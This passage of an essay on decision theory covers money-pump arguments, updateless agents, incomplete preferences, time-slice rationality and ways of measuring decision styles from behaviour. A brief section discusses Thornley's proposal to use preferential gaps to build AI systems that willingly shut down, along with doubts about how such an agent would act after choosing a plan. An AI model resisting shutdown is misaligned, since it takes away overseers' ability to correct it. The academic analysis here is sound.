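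The obvious objection is that an updateless agent knowingly gives up $100 for nothing. It pays because of a prize it could have won only if the coin had landed on heads, and it knows that the coin landed on tails.

One reader of Nesov's post offered a more familiar case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery, one of which will win $10,000. You are not at home, so your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a ticket for you. It loses, and he asks you for the money. Many people would feel they owed it to him. But another reader replied that you have a long-term relationship with Bob, and that paying him is an investment in it. Nesov excludes this kind of reason by making the deal unique.

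Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* objects to a closely related theory because its defenders judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent. Suppose you can see inside two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. People who would take only one box usually end up rich. Schwarz still thinks it is rational to take both, because doing so gets you $1,000 more whatever they contain. The same objection can be made in Omega's case. Being a person who pays is worth $4,950, but this doesn't show that paying is rational once the coin has landed on tails.

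A symmetrical version of the case makes refusing harder to defend. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 every time, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. The payer can now defend her choice without appealing to what she would have won had the coin landed differently. The refuser can still answer that, at the moment of choice, handing over $100 only makes her poorer.

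Another difficulty is deciding which original beliefs the agent should use. A reader of Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. Judged before the agent meets either, paying Omega is the better policy only if No-mega is less than about half as likely as Omega. An updateless agent that had originally thought No-mega more likely than this would refuse Omega even after learning that No-mega didn't exist, because it would always act on its early guess about which beings it might meet.

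A person can also refuse to pay without disapproving of her past decisions. Suppose a woman promises herself before the toss that she will pay, and then refuses after tails. She approves of making the promise, given what she knew before the toss, and of breaking it, given what she knows now. Her preferences never change and she passes the repaired test of endorsement at every point, but she still doesn't carry out her plan.

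## Whether inconsistency over time is a fault

The woman who promises to pay Omega and then refuses has dropped a plan, but it isn't obvious that she has done anything wrong. To show that inconsistency over time is a fault, we would need to show that it makes people lose something they care about. The money-pump argument is the most famous attempt to show this.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, describes a tenant who is choosing between three apartments with the same rent:

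| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A because it is larger and has a better view. She prefers C to B because it is larger still and has a shorter commute, and A to C because it has a better view and an even shorter commute. Suppose she has A, and a rental agency charges her $1 for each swap:

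| Swap | Apartment she now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | B | $1 |
| B for C | C | $2 |
| C for A | A | $3 |

She has the apartment she started with and $3 less, and the agency can begin again. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) tells a similar story about a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor is back on the original contract and has paid the dean $60.

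The tenant's preferences never change, and she always takes the option she ranks higher, so she is consistent state by state. The argument therefore gives her no reason to value that kind of consistency. If it works, it shows that someone can be perfectly consistent in this sense and still defeat her own ends.

Agents that reverse their plans can lose money in much the same way. If the present-biased agent is due to receive 100 on day 30, it will pay 1 on day 0 to exchange that for 120 on day 31. When day 30 comes, it will pay another 1 to change back, so it ends up with the original 100 but has lost 2 on the exchanges.

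To conclude that the tenant's preferences are irrational, we need five assumptions:

- She really is back where she started.
- The options she has already turned down don't affect what she should choose now.
- She can't avoid the loss just by looking ahead.
- The three swaps are the acts of one agent.
- The loss matters to her.

### Whether she is back where she started

The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a popular version of the argument. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time paying for taxis that take her in circles. The argument doesn't determine which city she should prefer, since any of the six possible rankings of the three cities would prevent this.

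But suppose she lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend her weekends in San Jose. Then she has good reasons to keep going round, and the fares are an ordinary living expense. Other people value the circuit itself, like a child who pays to ride a carousel and hasn't wasted her money just because she gets off where she got on.

Decision theorists deal with these cases by describing outcomes more fully. For Gustafsson, a final outcome includes everything the agent cares about. So being in San Francisco on Monday is a different outcome from being there on Saturday, and the child's outcome includes the ride. Neither the traveler nor the child ends up with what she had before minus some money, so neither is a victim of a money pump.

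The danger is that we could excuse any circle this way, just as we could find a preference function to fit any policy. The tenant might insist that having A after trying the others is different from having had it all along. Thoma's answer draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that we want outcomes for the properties we think they have. The tenant wants space, a view, a short commute and money. If she wouldn't spend an afternoon signing three leases for its own sake, she doesn't care about the extra detail, and she is back where she started.

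### Options she has already turned down

When the tenant has C and the agency offers her A for $1, she can no longer get A for free. Gustafsson assumes that this lost opportunity is irrelevant, the condition we called separability. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that this assumption gives agents no memory. Strictly speaking, they can remember what they turned down, but the memory can't affect which remaining options are acceptable.

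The tenant could easily protect herself by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up A for B, she would refuse C because she prefers A to C. She would end up with B for $1, which she prefers to keeping A. But she also prefers C to B, so the policy makes her act against one of her preferences.

In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) argues that this is acceptable. If the tenant had to choose once from all three apartments, she would have to take one even though she preferred another, so she already needs a rule for choosing when her preferences form a circle. One such rule excludes an option if she prefers some other option both to it and to everything she likes less than it. C is the only option she likes less than paying $3 for A. She prefers getting A for free to both, so the rule excludes paying $3 for A. It doesn't exclude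 getting any of the three apartments for free.

She has to apply the rule to the whole series and remember the result. Gustafsson points out that the rule won't protect her if she reconsiders at each step and considers only the remaining options. Once she has C, she can no longer have A for free, so the rule doesn't exclude paying for it.

### People who can't compare everything

The policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down works better for people with incomplete preferences. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) describes someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and doesn't prefer either one. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added, even though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.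 Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

Someone with a gap in her preferences can also lose money. Suppose she has the egg, swaps it for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg with a dollar less. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but her preferences don't require either one. If she follows the policy, she refuses the second swap, because she has already turned down the egg without the loss. She keeps the album, and since she doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar less, refusing doesn't make her worse off by her own preferences.

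Thornley proves that this is true of any agent who has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what trades people will offer her, and can predict her later choices. Suppose she turns down X and must then choose between Y and Z. She would have turned down X only if at least one of them was no worse than X. If the policy excludes Y because it is worse than X, then Z must be no worse than X. She can't prefer Y to Z, because Z would then be worse than Y and, by transitivity, worse than X. The policy therefore never makes her reject something she prefers to what it allows. The proof doesn't work for the tenant, whose preferences aren't transitive.

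Thornley criticises the use of coherence arguments to show that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Proponents often cite theorems that supposedly prove that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose strategies that are worse for them in some respect and better in none. Thornley replies that none of these theorems proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't mention losses. The complete class theorem does concern such strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments can establish the conclusion only with further assumptions about how agents choose, such as that they won't follow Thornley's policy. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence also rely on completeness, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails.

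In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turns the policy into a general rule. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences. Among these, it picks one that wasn't worse than any of the others at an earlier point. The second step only breaks ties, so the agent never has to act against a preference. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never choose a plan when a strictly better one is available. This holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents, even under uncertainty. For naive agents, though, the probability of an event must not depend on what they plan to do after it, which excludes cases with predictors like Omega. The agent's preferences needn't be fully transitive, but they can't contain a circle like the tenant's.

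Petersen was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences choose strategies that are worse by the agents' own standards. The question matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using such gaps to design AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button.

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reader objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's post has a relevant example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it didn't prefer the hay, and if it faced the same choice again it might go to the water. The reader's concern is still reasonable for a shutdown button, where what matters is what the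 machine does after it has picked a plan.

An agent with a preferential gap can't satisfy Lin's formal definition if lacking a preference means giving two options the same score. The egg would need the same score as the album, and so would the egg with a dollar. The egg would then score the same with or without the dollar, but the woman prefers to have the dollar. So someone can lack a style in Lin's sense without being open to a money pump.

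Thornley's policy has an awkward consequence in a case that Thoma takes from the philosopher John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son. Abraham can't compare obeying God with saving Isaac, so he may choose either, and he sets off up the mountain. Halfway up, he reconsiders. The trust between father and son is already damaged, but he still can't compare the two options. Going home now would be worse than never having left, which is an option he turned down, so the policy requires him to go on and kill his son.

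This doesn't go against any of Abraham's preferences, but it seems absurd for the damaged trust to decide the matter. It seems better to say that he may turn back and accept the loss. Thoma defends the policy by replying that the loss is small and happens once. If Abraham kept going up and down the mountain, he would look much more clearly irrational. This suggests that a single avoidable loss can be a poor reason to call someone irrational, and that a long series of them is a better one.

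### An argument without trades

Ordinary life involves constant choices, so someone whose choices are inconsistent can waste time or money even if nobody tries to exploit them. This is a natural reply to people who dismiss money pumps because nobody is likely to try one on them.

The toy coherence theorem about the woman who cares only where she lives at the end makes a related point without any trades. The proof works backwards, extending the reasoning about the three towns to earlier dates. On any earlier date, a place is worth as much as the best final place she can reach from it. So if her choices between two places conflict on that date, the final places she goes on to reach from them must also be equally good.

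But this reasoning assumes that a choice shows which option is at least as good, so it leaves no room for preferential gaps. Suppose the woman with the album chooses it over the egg with a dollar on one occasion, and chooses the egg alone over the album on another. She also takes the egg with a dollar whenever the only alternative is the egg alone. The only values that fit all three choices make the egg, the album and the egg with a dollar equally good. Yet none of these choices left her with less than something else on offer. The theorem identifies behaviour that doesn't fit any useful set of values for final results, and we would need a further argument to show that such behaviour harms anyone.

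### Seeing the trades coming

Gustafsson counts a series of offers as a money pump only if the agent knows the whole series in advance. Otherwise, the agent might lose money just because the person making the offers knew more.

With this knowledge, she can escape the agency's first scheme, provided it stops making offers as soon as she refuses one. She knows that if she had C, she would pay to return to A. Swapping B for C would therefore leave her with A and $3 less. She prefers to keep B, so she makes the first swap and refuses the second. Foresight also helps the present-biased agent, which won't pay for the 120 on day 0 if it knows it will pay to change back on day 30.

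However, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found a scheme that works against agents with foresight. In Thoma's version, the agency makes three offers whether or not the tenant accepts them, always for the next apartment in the circle. Suppose again that each swap costs $1, and that her preferences are strong enough for a few dollars not to change them. The table shows where she will end up if she works backwards from the last offer:

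| Apartment she has | One offer left | Two offers left | Three offers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | **A** |
| B | C | A | |
| C | A | | |

At the start, she sees that keeping A will lead to C, while swapping it for B will lead back to A with $3 less. She prefers A to C even at that price, so she swaps. She makes all three swaps and loses $3, as she foresaw.

There is a problem with this reasoning too. To work backwards, the tenant has to predict what she would do at points she could reach only by making a mistake. If she had made one, she might no longer trust herself to choose rationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this worry with problems in which the best move at each point ends the series. For example, the agency might say:

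1. Pay $1 now and you can keep A for good.
2. If you refuse, you can take C for free, and we're finished.
3. If you refuse that as well, you can choose between A and B, both for free.

Suppose it is rational for her to refuse the first offer. She would then reach the second without having made a mistake, so she could still trust herself. If it were rational to refuse that offer too, she would go on to choose B over A. But she prefers C to B, so she should take C at the second offer. And she prefers A with $1 less to C, so she should have paid the $1 at the first offer. Refusing the first offer therefore can't have been rational, so she pays $1 for an apartment she could have had for nothing.

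A resolute tenant would refuse twice and take A. So sticking to a plan protects someone with circular preferences, but foresight doesn't if they decide afresh each time. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice, partly because it requires the tenant to let lost opportunities affect what she does now.

### One agent or several

Even if every swap is foreseeable, the series is a mistake only if someone is responsible for all of it. According to the philosopher Brian Hedden's theory of time-slice rationality, the requirements of rationality apply only to what a person believes, wants and does at any one time. DiGiovanni uses this view to argue that rationality doesn't require dynamic consistency. On this view, you today and you tomorrow are different decision-makers who mostly share the same values but may have different evidence, and neither chooses the whole series.

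DiGiovanni's main example is a version of the case with a predictor and two boxes you can see into. Beforehand, you would like to be someone who takes only one box, but once you see what is in them, taking both gets you more. DiGiovanni considers several objections:

- **You can decide in advance for your later self.** You can if you have some way of binding yourself, and then you should. But merely intending to take one box doesn't bind you, any more than supporting a social norm obliges other people to follow it.
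- **There is always some delay between intending and acting.** Usually nothing relevant changes in between, or the intention settles what you do and leaves nothing to decide. Seeing the boxes is different, because it gives you new information before you choose.
- **Your later self shares your values and wants you both to be rich.** She does, but she can't change what is in the boxes.

The tenant is a harder case for this view. She learns nothing between swaps, and she would always rather have A for free than pay $3 for it. Her time slices have the same evidence and preferences, so a difference of perspective can't explain the loss. A defender of time-slice rationality could still say that each time slice does the best she can with the options she has, or could blame the preferences themselves. If the agency offered all three apartments at once, the tenant would prefer another apartment to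 whichever one she chose, and some philosophers think this alone makes her irrational. Thoma replies that never choosing an option when you prefer another is a good rule only for people whose preferences let them follow it.

The present-biased agent fits the view better. Its time slices on day 0 and day 30 disagree, and they lose money as two neighbours do when they sue each other over a fence. The loss is unfortunate, but neither neighbour has necessarily acted irrationally.

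Edward McClennen's defence of resolute choice suggests that an agent's time slices should cooperate, as neighbours should. Suppose a woman wants to watch one episode of a television series and then work. She knows that after the first episode she will want to watch a second, so she watches nothing. Both before and after the first episode, she would rather watch just one than none. Both time slices would therefore do better if the later one stuck to the plan of watching one.

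Thoma doubts that this is real cooperation. Suppose a farmer harvests half his field, takes a break and comes back to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest, hoping for help in return. Returning the favour would be nice, but he never agreed to it, and if he doesn't care about being nice, refusing doesn't defeat any of his goals. If the later time slice is a separate agent, she is in the same position, because she didn't make the plan. If she is the same agent with new preferences, it is unclear why she should serve the ones she no longer has.

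The philosopher Michael Bratman also objects that the earlier time slice is gone when the later one has to choose, so there is nobody left to cooperate with. His own case for stable plans is that agents like us can't reconsider everything all the time, so we settle some questions in advance and arrange the rest of our lives around the answers. A woman who plans to spend August in Rome can rent out her apartment for the month only if she can count on still wanting to go, or on going anyway.

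According to Thoma, Bratman argues that governing oneself over time involves wanting to do so, and that agents who rely on plans are under rational pressure to govern themselves, at least partly because planning is useful. This pressure gives the woman with the television series a reason to stop after one episode even if she now prefers to watch another. But a defender of time-slice rationality can accept that planning is useful and still ask why a person who no longer wants to govern herself should care.

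### What the loss is measured against

This question also arises for the tenant's $3. Many decision theorists think an agent's preferences between complete outcomes determine what counts as a loss. Thoma argues that this view makes it hard to explain what is wrong with being money pumped. The tenant would rather have A for free than pay $3 for it, but she would also rather have C than B, and she prefers something else to whatever she ends up with. It is therefore unclear why going against the first preference should be worse than going against the others.

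In the thesis, Thoma claimed that no rule based only on such preferences could allow C and forbid paying for A. The rule in the 2024 paper does this, so the claim was too strong. But Thoma gives another reason to look beyond preferences, because they can be mistaken. Someone who cares most about healthy food usually prefers the salad in the cafeteria. If she still prefers it on a day when it is made of sausage, she has made a mistake by her own standards. Similarly, if the tenant still wanted money but somehow preferred A with $3 less to A for free, paying would still be a waste.

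Thoma therefore measures loss against a person's more basic desires, such as the tenant's for space, a view, a short commute and money. Paying $3 to return to A leaves her with less money and satisfies none of her other desires any better. Measuring loss this way explains why falling for the money pump seems so foolish, but it makes it harder to show that she should give up her circular preferences.

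This is because her desires don't determine a single ranking of the apartments. C is best for space, B for the view and A for the commute. If she has to rank them, several rankings may reflect what she wants equally well. She can then keep her circular preferences and refuse one swap that she would normally accept. As long as some reasonable ranking supports refusing, she hasn't neglected any of her desires.

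We could try to avoid this result by defining a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another when only those two are available. On this definition, the tenant counts as preferring B when she refuses C, so she can't act against her preference. But her preferences can change from one offer to the next. Suppose space matters most to her during the first two offers, and she ranks C above B and B above A. By the third, she is tired of commuting and ranks A first, even if she has to pay for it. Her preferences are never circular at any one time, but she still loses $3.

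| | Her preferences stay the same | Her preferences change between offers |
|---|---|---|
| No circle | She doesn't lose money this way | She may lose money |
| Circle | She loses money if she always follows them | She may stop in time |

So a tenant whose preferences change over time can lose money even if they aren't circular, and a tenant with circular preferences can avoid losing money if they change at the right moment. To be safe without relying on luck or good timing, a tenant needs preferences that are stable and not circular.

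### Wanting to be steady

Thoma concludes that she has a decisive reason to protect herself in this way, rather than by refusing a swap when she needs to, only if she wants her dispositions to choose to be stable over time and from one set of options to another. Refusing a swap today that she would accept on any other day would then make her choices less stable than she wants. For people who don't want this stability, instrumental rationality, which is about taking good means to one's ends, doesn't require avoiding circles. Thoma argues that the same is true of independence, the axiom that Buchak's cautious gamblers violate.

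People without this desire still can't do whatever they like. They have reason to avoid results that are clearly bad by their own standards when an equally reasonable series of choices would prevent them, but they can do this case by case.

One argument for being steady anyway is that people forget things and don't know what choices they will face. If the tenant relies on refusing at the right moment, she may forget that she once had A and pay to get it back. Stable preferences that don't form a circle would protect her even if she forgot. Thoma accepts that this is an advantage, but says we can't use it to defend rules for agents who are certain about everything, including their future choices.

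Steadiness also has a drawback, which Thoma shows with a puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears an electric device with 1,000 settings. Each step up gives him $10,000 and increases the current so slightly that he can't feel the difference. The last setting is excruciating, and he would give back all the money to return to the first. Like the woman who puts off her memo, he has to stop somewhere, although no single step seems to do any harm.

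Suppose he decides to stop at setting 300. If he is perfectly steady, he must also refuse to go from 300 to 301 when someone offers him only that step on another day. He would then give up $10,000 to avoid a change he can't feel. It seems more sensible to stop at 300 during the long series and accept the single step when it is offered alone.

Whether someone should want to be consistent also depends on how she feels about changes in her own preferences. A woman's favourite film might depend on her mood, for example. She may be glad of this and have no wish to watch the same kind of film every night, but still want to get rid of her worst moods and the choices she makes in them. Her preferences about her own preferences then determine which changes count as inconsistency and which are just part of her taste. On this view, we can't use consistency as a neutral standard for discovering what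 she really wants, because we have to know a good deal about what she wants before we can say where she has been inconsistent.

### What a lasting goal requires

The strongest reply to Thoma is that anyone who wants something that takes a long time to achieve needs her later choices to build on her earlier ones, so the desire for steadiness isn't an optional taste.

Suppose a woman wants to play in an amateur orchestra and would be happy with the viola, the cello or the oboe. Her skill on an instrument rises one level with each year of practice and falls one level with each year away from it, and the orchestra requires level three. If she sticks to any of the three, she can join after three years. But after a year on the viola she prefers the cello, after a year on the cello she prefers the oboe, and after a year on the oboe she prefers the viola again. If she switches each time, she will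 never get past level one or join an orchestra, even though nobody has exploited her and each change may have seemed reasonable.

Her goal gives her a reason to want steadiness, even if she doesn't want it for its own sake. The same is true of anyone who wants to raise a child, finish a book or save for a house. An agent with a lasting goal will tend to benefit from removing the inconsistencies that get in the way of that goal, which is a good reason to take seriously Grace's claim that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour.

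Thoma could accept nearly all of this, since it makes the requirement depend on what the person wants. The disagreement is about how many people have the relevant desire, and the reply seems right about that, because almost everyone has some goals that take years.

But a goal gives someone reason to be consistent only as far as the goal requires. The would-be musician has a reason to settle on an instrument but not on a favourite film. She could also practise the cello for three years because she had decided to, while her preferences kept changing. For some goals it is better to be unpredictable. If the aggressive card player raised with every bad hand or with none, his opponents would soon learn what his bets meant.

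A lasting goal can be a reason to change one's preference function. If a man has put off his work every day for weeks, he may have been applying the same rule for weighing today against tomorrow the whole time. If he wants the work done, he has a good reason to stop applying that rule.

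## What behaviour can show about an agent's consistency

An observer who watches the man put off his work every day can't see why he does it. He may be applying one fixed rule for weighing today against tomorrow, he may want something different each morning, or he may want to do the work all along and keep failing to start. Lin measures decision styles from choices alone, so the value of those measurements depends on how much we can learn from choices.

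### Playstyle Distance

Lin's main measure, Playstyle Distance, compares what two agents do in situations that both of them have met. It has four steps:

1. Sort every situation in each agent's record into one of a limited number of discrete states.
2. Keep only the states that both agents reached.
3. In each of these shared states, compare how often the two agents take each action.
4. Average the results.

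Two screenshots of the same bend in a racing game hardly ever match pixel for pixel, so raw screenshots would leave almost nothing to compare. Lin therefore first trains a neural network to turn each screen into one of about a million codes. The training rewards codes that keep enough information to redraw the screen and predict the player's next action.

For the third step, Lin uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on turning one set of frequencies into the other by moving shares of an agent's choices between actions. Moving a share *m* to an action *d* units away adds m × d² to a total, and the distance is the square root of the smallest possible total.

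Suppose two drivers face the same two states and can either brake or coast, two actions that are one unit apart. In the first state, one driver brakes 90% of the time and the other 50%. To make them match, we have to move 40% of one driver's choices in that state by one unit.

| Shared state | First driver brakes | Second driver brakes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | 0.9 | 0.5 | √0.4 = 0.632 |
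| Gentle bend | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | | | **0.316** |

This average gives both states equal weight. Lin usually gives more weight to the states that the agents visit more often. If sharp bends make up 80% of the first driver's visits to shared states and 60% of the second's, the averages weighted by each driver's visits are 0.506 and 0.379, and the distance is their midpoint, 0.443.

The cautious and aggressive card players act alike after high and low bets but always differ after medium ones. The distance between their behaviour is 0 for high bets, 0 for low bets and 1 for medium bets, which averages 1/3. If their opponents only ever bet high, the average distance would be 0, even though the players have different preferences.

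### How well it identifies agents

Lin tests the measure by trying to identify agents. The method compares a sample of play from an unknown agent with a labelled sample from each candidate and picks the closest.

In the racing simulator TORCS, the candidates were 25 versions of a rule-based driver. They combined five target speeds, from 60 to 80 km/h, with five levels of random noise in the steering and acceleration. The method identified 69.73% of the samples, compared with the 4% expected from guessing. With raw screen images as the states, it did no better than guessing.

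Lin trained one agent on the number puzzle 2048 for 10 million games and saved a copy after every million. The method treated the ten copies as ten players and identified the right one from a single game 98.90% of the time.

The Go experiment used 200 human players, ranked from first to ninth dan (the grades for strong players). The table gives the percentage of players that Playstyle Distance identified correctly when it had equal numbers of known and unknown games from each player.

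| Moves and states used | 5 games | 10 games | 25 games | 50 games | 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten moves, 65,536 states | 11.5% | 33.5% | 71.0% | 87.0% | **97.0%** |
| Whole games, 65,536 states | 5.5% | 11.5% | 20.0% | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| Whole games, many more states | 8.0% | 39.5% | 75.5% | 88.5% | 96.5% |

Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (2024), which first reported the experiment, also reports a test of a related score with one known and one unknown game from each player. This identified only 3% of the players. Go players' habits are therefore very distinctive, but it takes dozens of games to see them.

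*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a study of chess, was the forerunner of the Go experiment. The researchers trained a neural network to turn each game into a list of numbers, so that games by the same player ended up close together. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled games from each player, the network identified the right player out of 2,844 candidates 98% of the time.

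Much of this success came from openings, which many players memorise. A far cruder method that used only five opening moves was right 93% of the time. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues removed everything before move 15, the crude method identified only about a quarter of the players, but the network still identified 86%. So players are also recognisable in positions they have probably never seen.

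### Recognisable agents that are not consistent

These results show that an agent's choices can be regular enough to identify it, but not that stable preferences produce the regularity. In TORCS, two drivers with the same target speed but different amounts of noise count as having different styles, although the extra noise only makes one of them clumsier. The ten players of 2048 were one agent at different stages of training, so the measure may have picked up what the agent had learned at each stage rather than what it was trying to achieve.

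The results also don't show that a player's style lasts. McIlroy-Young and colleagues collected games from an eight-year period and split each player's games at random into two samples. If a player had changed style halfway through, both samples would contain the old style and the new one, and the network could still match them.

An identifiable agent can also have circular preferences or keep abandoning its plans. The shopper who trades fruit in a circle makes the same trade whenever she has the same basket, so her behaviour would be exactly the same from one month to the next. The present-biased agent takes the early reward every time. Playstyle Distance compares choices one state at a time, so it cannot detect an abandoned plan or a series of trades that ends where it began.

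One person's behaviour can also look like that of two people. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues split a player's games by whether White opened by moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, the two groups were on average as far apart as games by different players. Lin's definition allows someone to have two styles, but the player may equally have one set of preferences that leads to different kinds of game.

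### Preferences and the way an agent acts on them

Even a perfect record of what an agent would do in every state doesn't determine what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair. One part is a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants. The other is a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, and which includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits an observed policy π if:

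p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. We need only choose the planner that produces π whatever the agent wants. Several very different explanations therefore fit the cautious card player equally well:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Chips, with 100 for certain worth 0.7 | Takes the best action |
| Nothing at all | Follows the same habits whatever she wants |
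| To do exactly what she does | Takes the best action |
| The opposite of what we thought | Takes the worst action |

Watching her play other games wouldn't help us choose between the explanations, because we could extend each one to fit whatever she did there. In the third row, her reward is the function that fits any policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation favours the wrong ones. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate her behaviour. The explanations in the second and third rows contain hardly anything else, so they are close to the shortest possible. The one in the fourth row is about as short as the first, since it only reverses the reward and the planner.

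A realistic account of a person would be longer, because it has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann have no proof that realistic explanations are always longer. Their point about reversed preferences doesn't depend on this, but like the rest of their argument, it assumes that the explanations are written in a reasonable language, where a short instruction can reverse a reward and a planner.

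A simple preference function can separate the cautious player from the erratic one, because her behaviour itself has a much shorter description than his. But we can't tell from simplicity whether she takes her best action or her worst, and Lin's definition requires her to take the best one.

In practice, people often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, if a player groans whenever she loses chips, we assume she wanted to keep them.

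In *Planning and preferences*, Lepauvre and Kiebel (2026) reanalysed a game in which 40 people accepted or rejected offers of one to four points. Accepting used up energy that they might need for later offers. The researchers assumed that everyone was trying to collect points, calculated the value of accepting each offer, and treated regular departures from these values as preferences. People accepted high offers and rejected low ones more often than the calculated values justified. They may have preferred big offers or used a shortcut to save thinking, but we can't tell which from their choices alone.

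### Testing each kind of consistency

If we make some assumptions about what an agent cares about, its choices can still be evidence for or against each kind of consistency. Each test needs a different record of those choices, and an agent can fail any of the tests without being inconsistent.

| Question | Record needed | Innocent explanation for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does its behaviour last? | Early and late choices in the same states | It has learned something |
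| Does it choose the same way when a state recurs? | Repeated choices | It is indifferent |
| Do its choices fit one ranking? | Choices from overlapping sets of options | The observer has left out something it cares about |
| Does it keep its plans? | A plan made in advance and the later choice | Its circumstances have changed |

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) makes a similar point about economics, where every test of stable preferences also tests further assumptions. Suppose 70% of people choose the safer of two gambles, but only 55% put a higher price on it. Their preferences may depend on how we ask, or they may make more random errors when they set prices.

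We could use Playstyle Distance to test whether an agent's behaviour lasts by comparing its early games with its late ones. We would also need to know how large a distance to expect by chance. If a card player raises half the time and we see ten hands from each period, she might raise six times in one and four in the other. This gives a distance of √0.2 ≈ 0.447, even though her tendency to raise hasn't changed. So we should compare the distance between early and late games with the distance between random halves of games from the same period.

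Some evidence suggests that people's preferences about money are stable over time. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) used choice tasks to estimate people's discount rates and attitudes to risk, and found that both were very stable.

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, gave people the same choices between gambles four times in one session. Across the 155 people and 47 pairs of gambles they analysed, any two of a person's choices from the same pair matched 80.7% of the time. The rate would be about the same if everyone had a favourite in each pair and picked it 89% of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80.

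The order of the questions made no difference, so Spicer and colleagues attribute most of the inconsistency to noise within the person. As people went on, they became more consistent and relied more on simple rules, but their choices came no closer to maximising expected value or expected utility. They may just have been settling into a habit, which an observer who looked only at how often the choices matched could mistake for people discovering what they really wanted.

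Economists often look for cycles in what people buy at different prices. Suppose a woman spends 10 on fruit each week. In the first week an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and in the second week the prices are swapped.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples and 4 pears, bought in week 1 | **10** | 8 |
| 4 apples and 2 pears, bought in week 2 | 8 | **10** |

Each week she could have bought the other basket and had 2 left over. If she prefers more fruit to less, her first purchase implies that she prefers the first basket, and her second implies the opposite.

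The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if an agent's purchases show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one basket is at least as good as another, the agent never buys the second when the first is strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with the quantity of goods fits them all.

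An agent's choices can violate GARP because the observer decides in advance that only the amounts of fruit matter. If the agent prefers pears one week and apples the next, and the observer counts the week as part of her state, her choices don't conflict.

The critical cost efficiency index is a common measure of how badly someone violates GARP. It is the largest fraction *e* for which a single utility function can rank each chosen basket at least as high as every basket that cost no more than *e* times the amount spent. A score of 1 means there are no violations, except possibly some that depend on exact ties in cost. The woman scores 0.8 because the other basket cost 80% of what she spent.

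Another index measures how much a trader could make from her. If the fruit keeps and he can trade in both directions between the weeks, he could buy each basket for 8 in the week when it is cheaper and sell it to her for 10 in the other. His profit would be 4 on sales of 20, or 20%.

A person can fail this test and still satisfy Lin's definition. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) uses GARP to measure the quality of people's decisions, and its working-paper version discusses why people might violate GARP. They may make slips or use mental shortcuts, or their choices may depend on an unobserved reference point. If the reference point stays fixed, the choices can still satisfy GARP, but they may not if it moves, as Lin's anchored function allows.

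Satisfying the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) doesn't show that someone carefully weighed the options. A shopper who always buys equal numbers of apples and pears will never violate GARP, even if she does it only to avoid thinking about prices.

To test dynamic consistency, we have to record an agent's plan in advance, as Halevy did, and track what changes before the agent carries it out. Offering to remove an option can provide further evidence, because an agent who pays for this probably expects to want something later that she now wants to avoid.

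### Consistency as a trait

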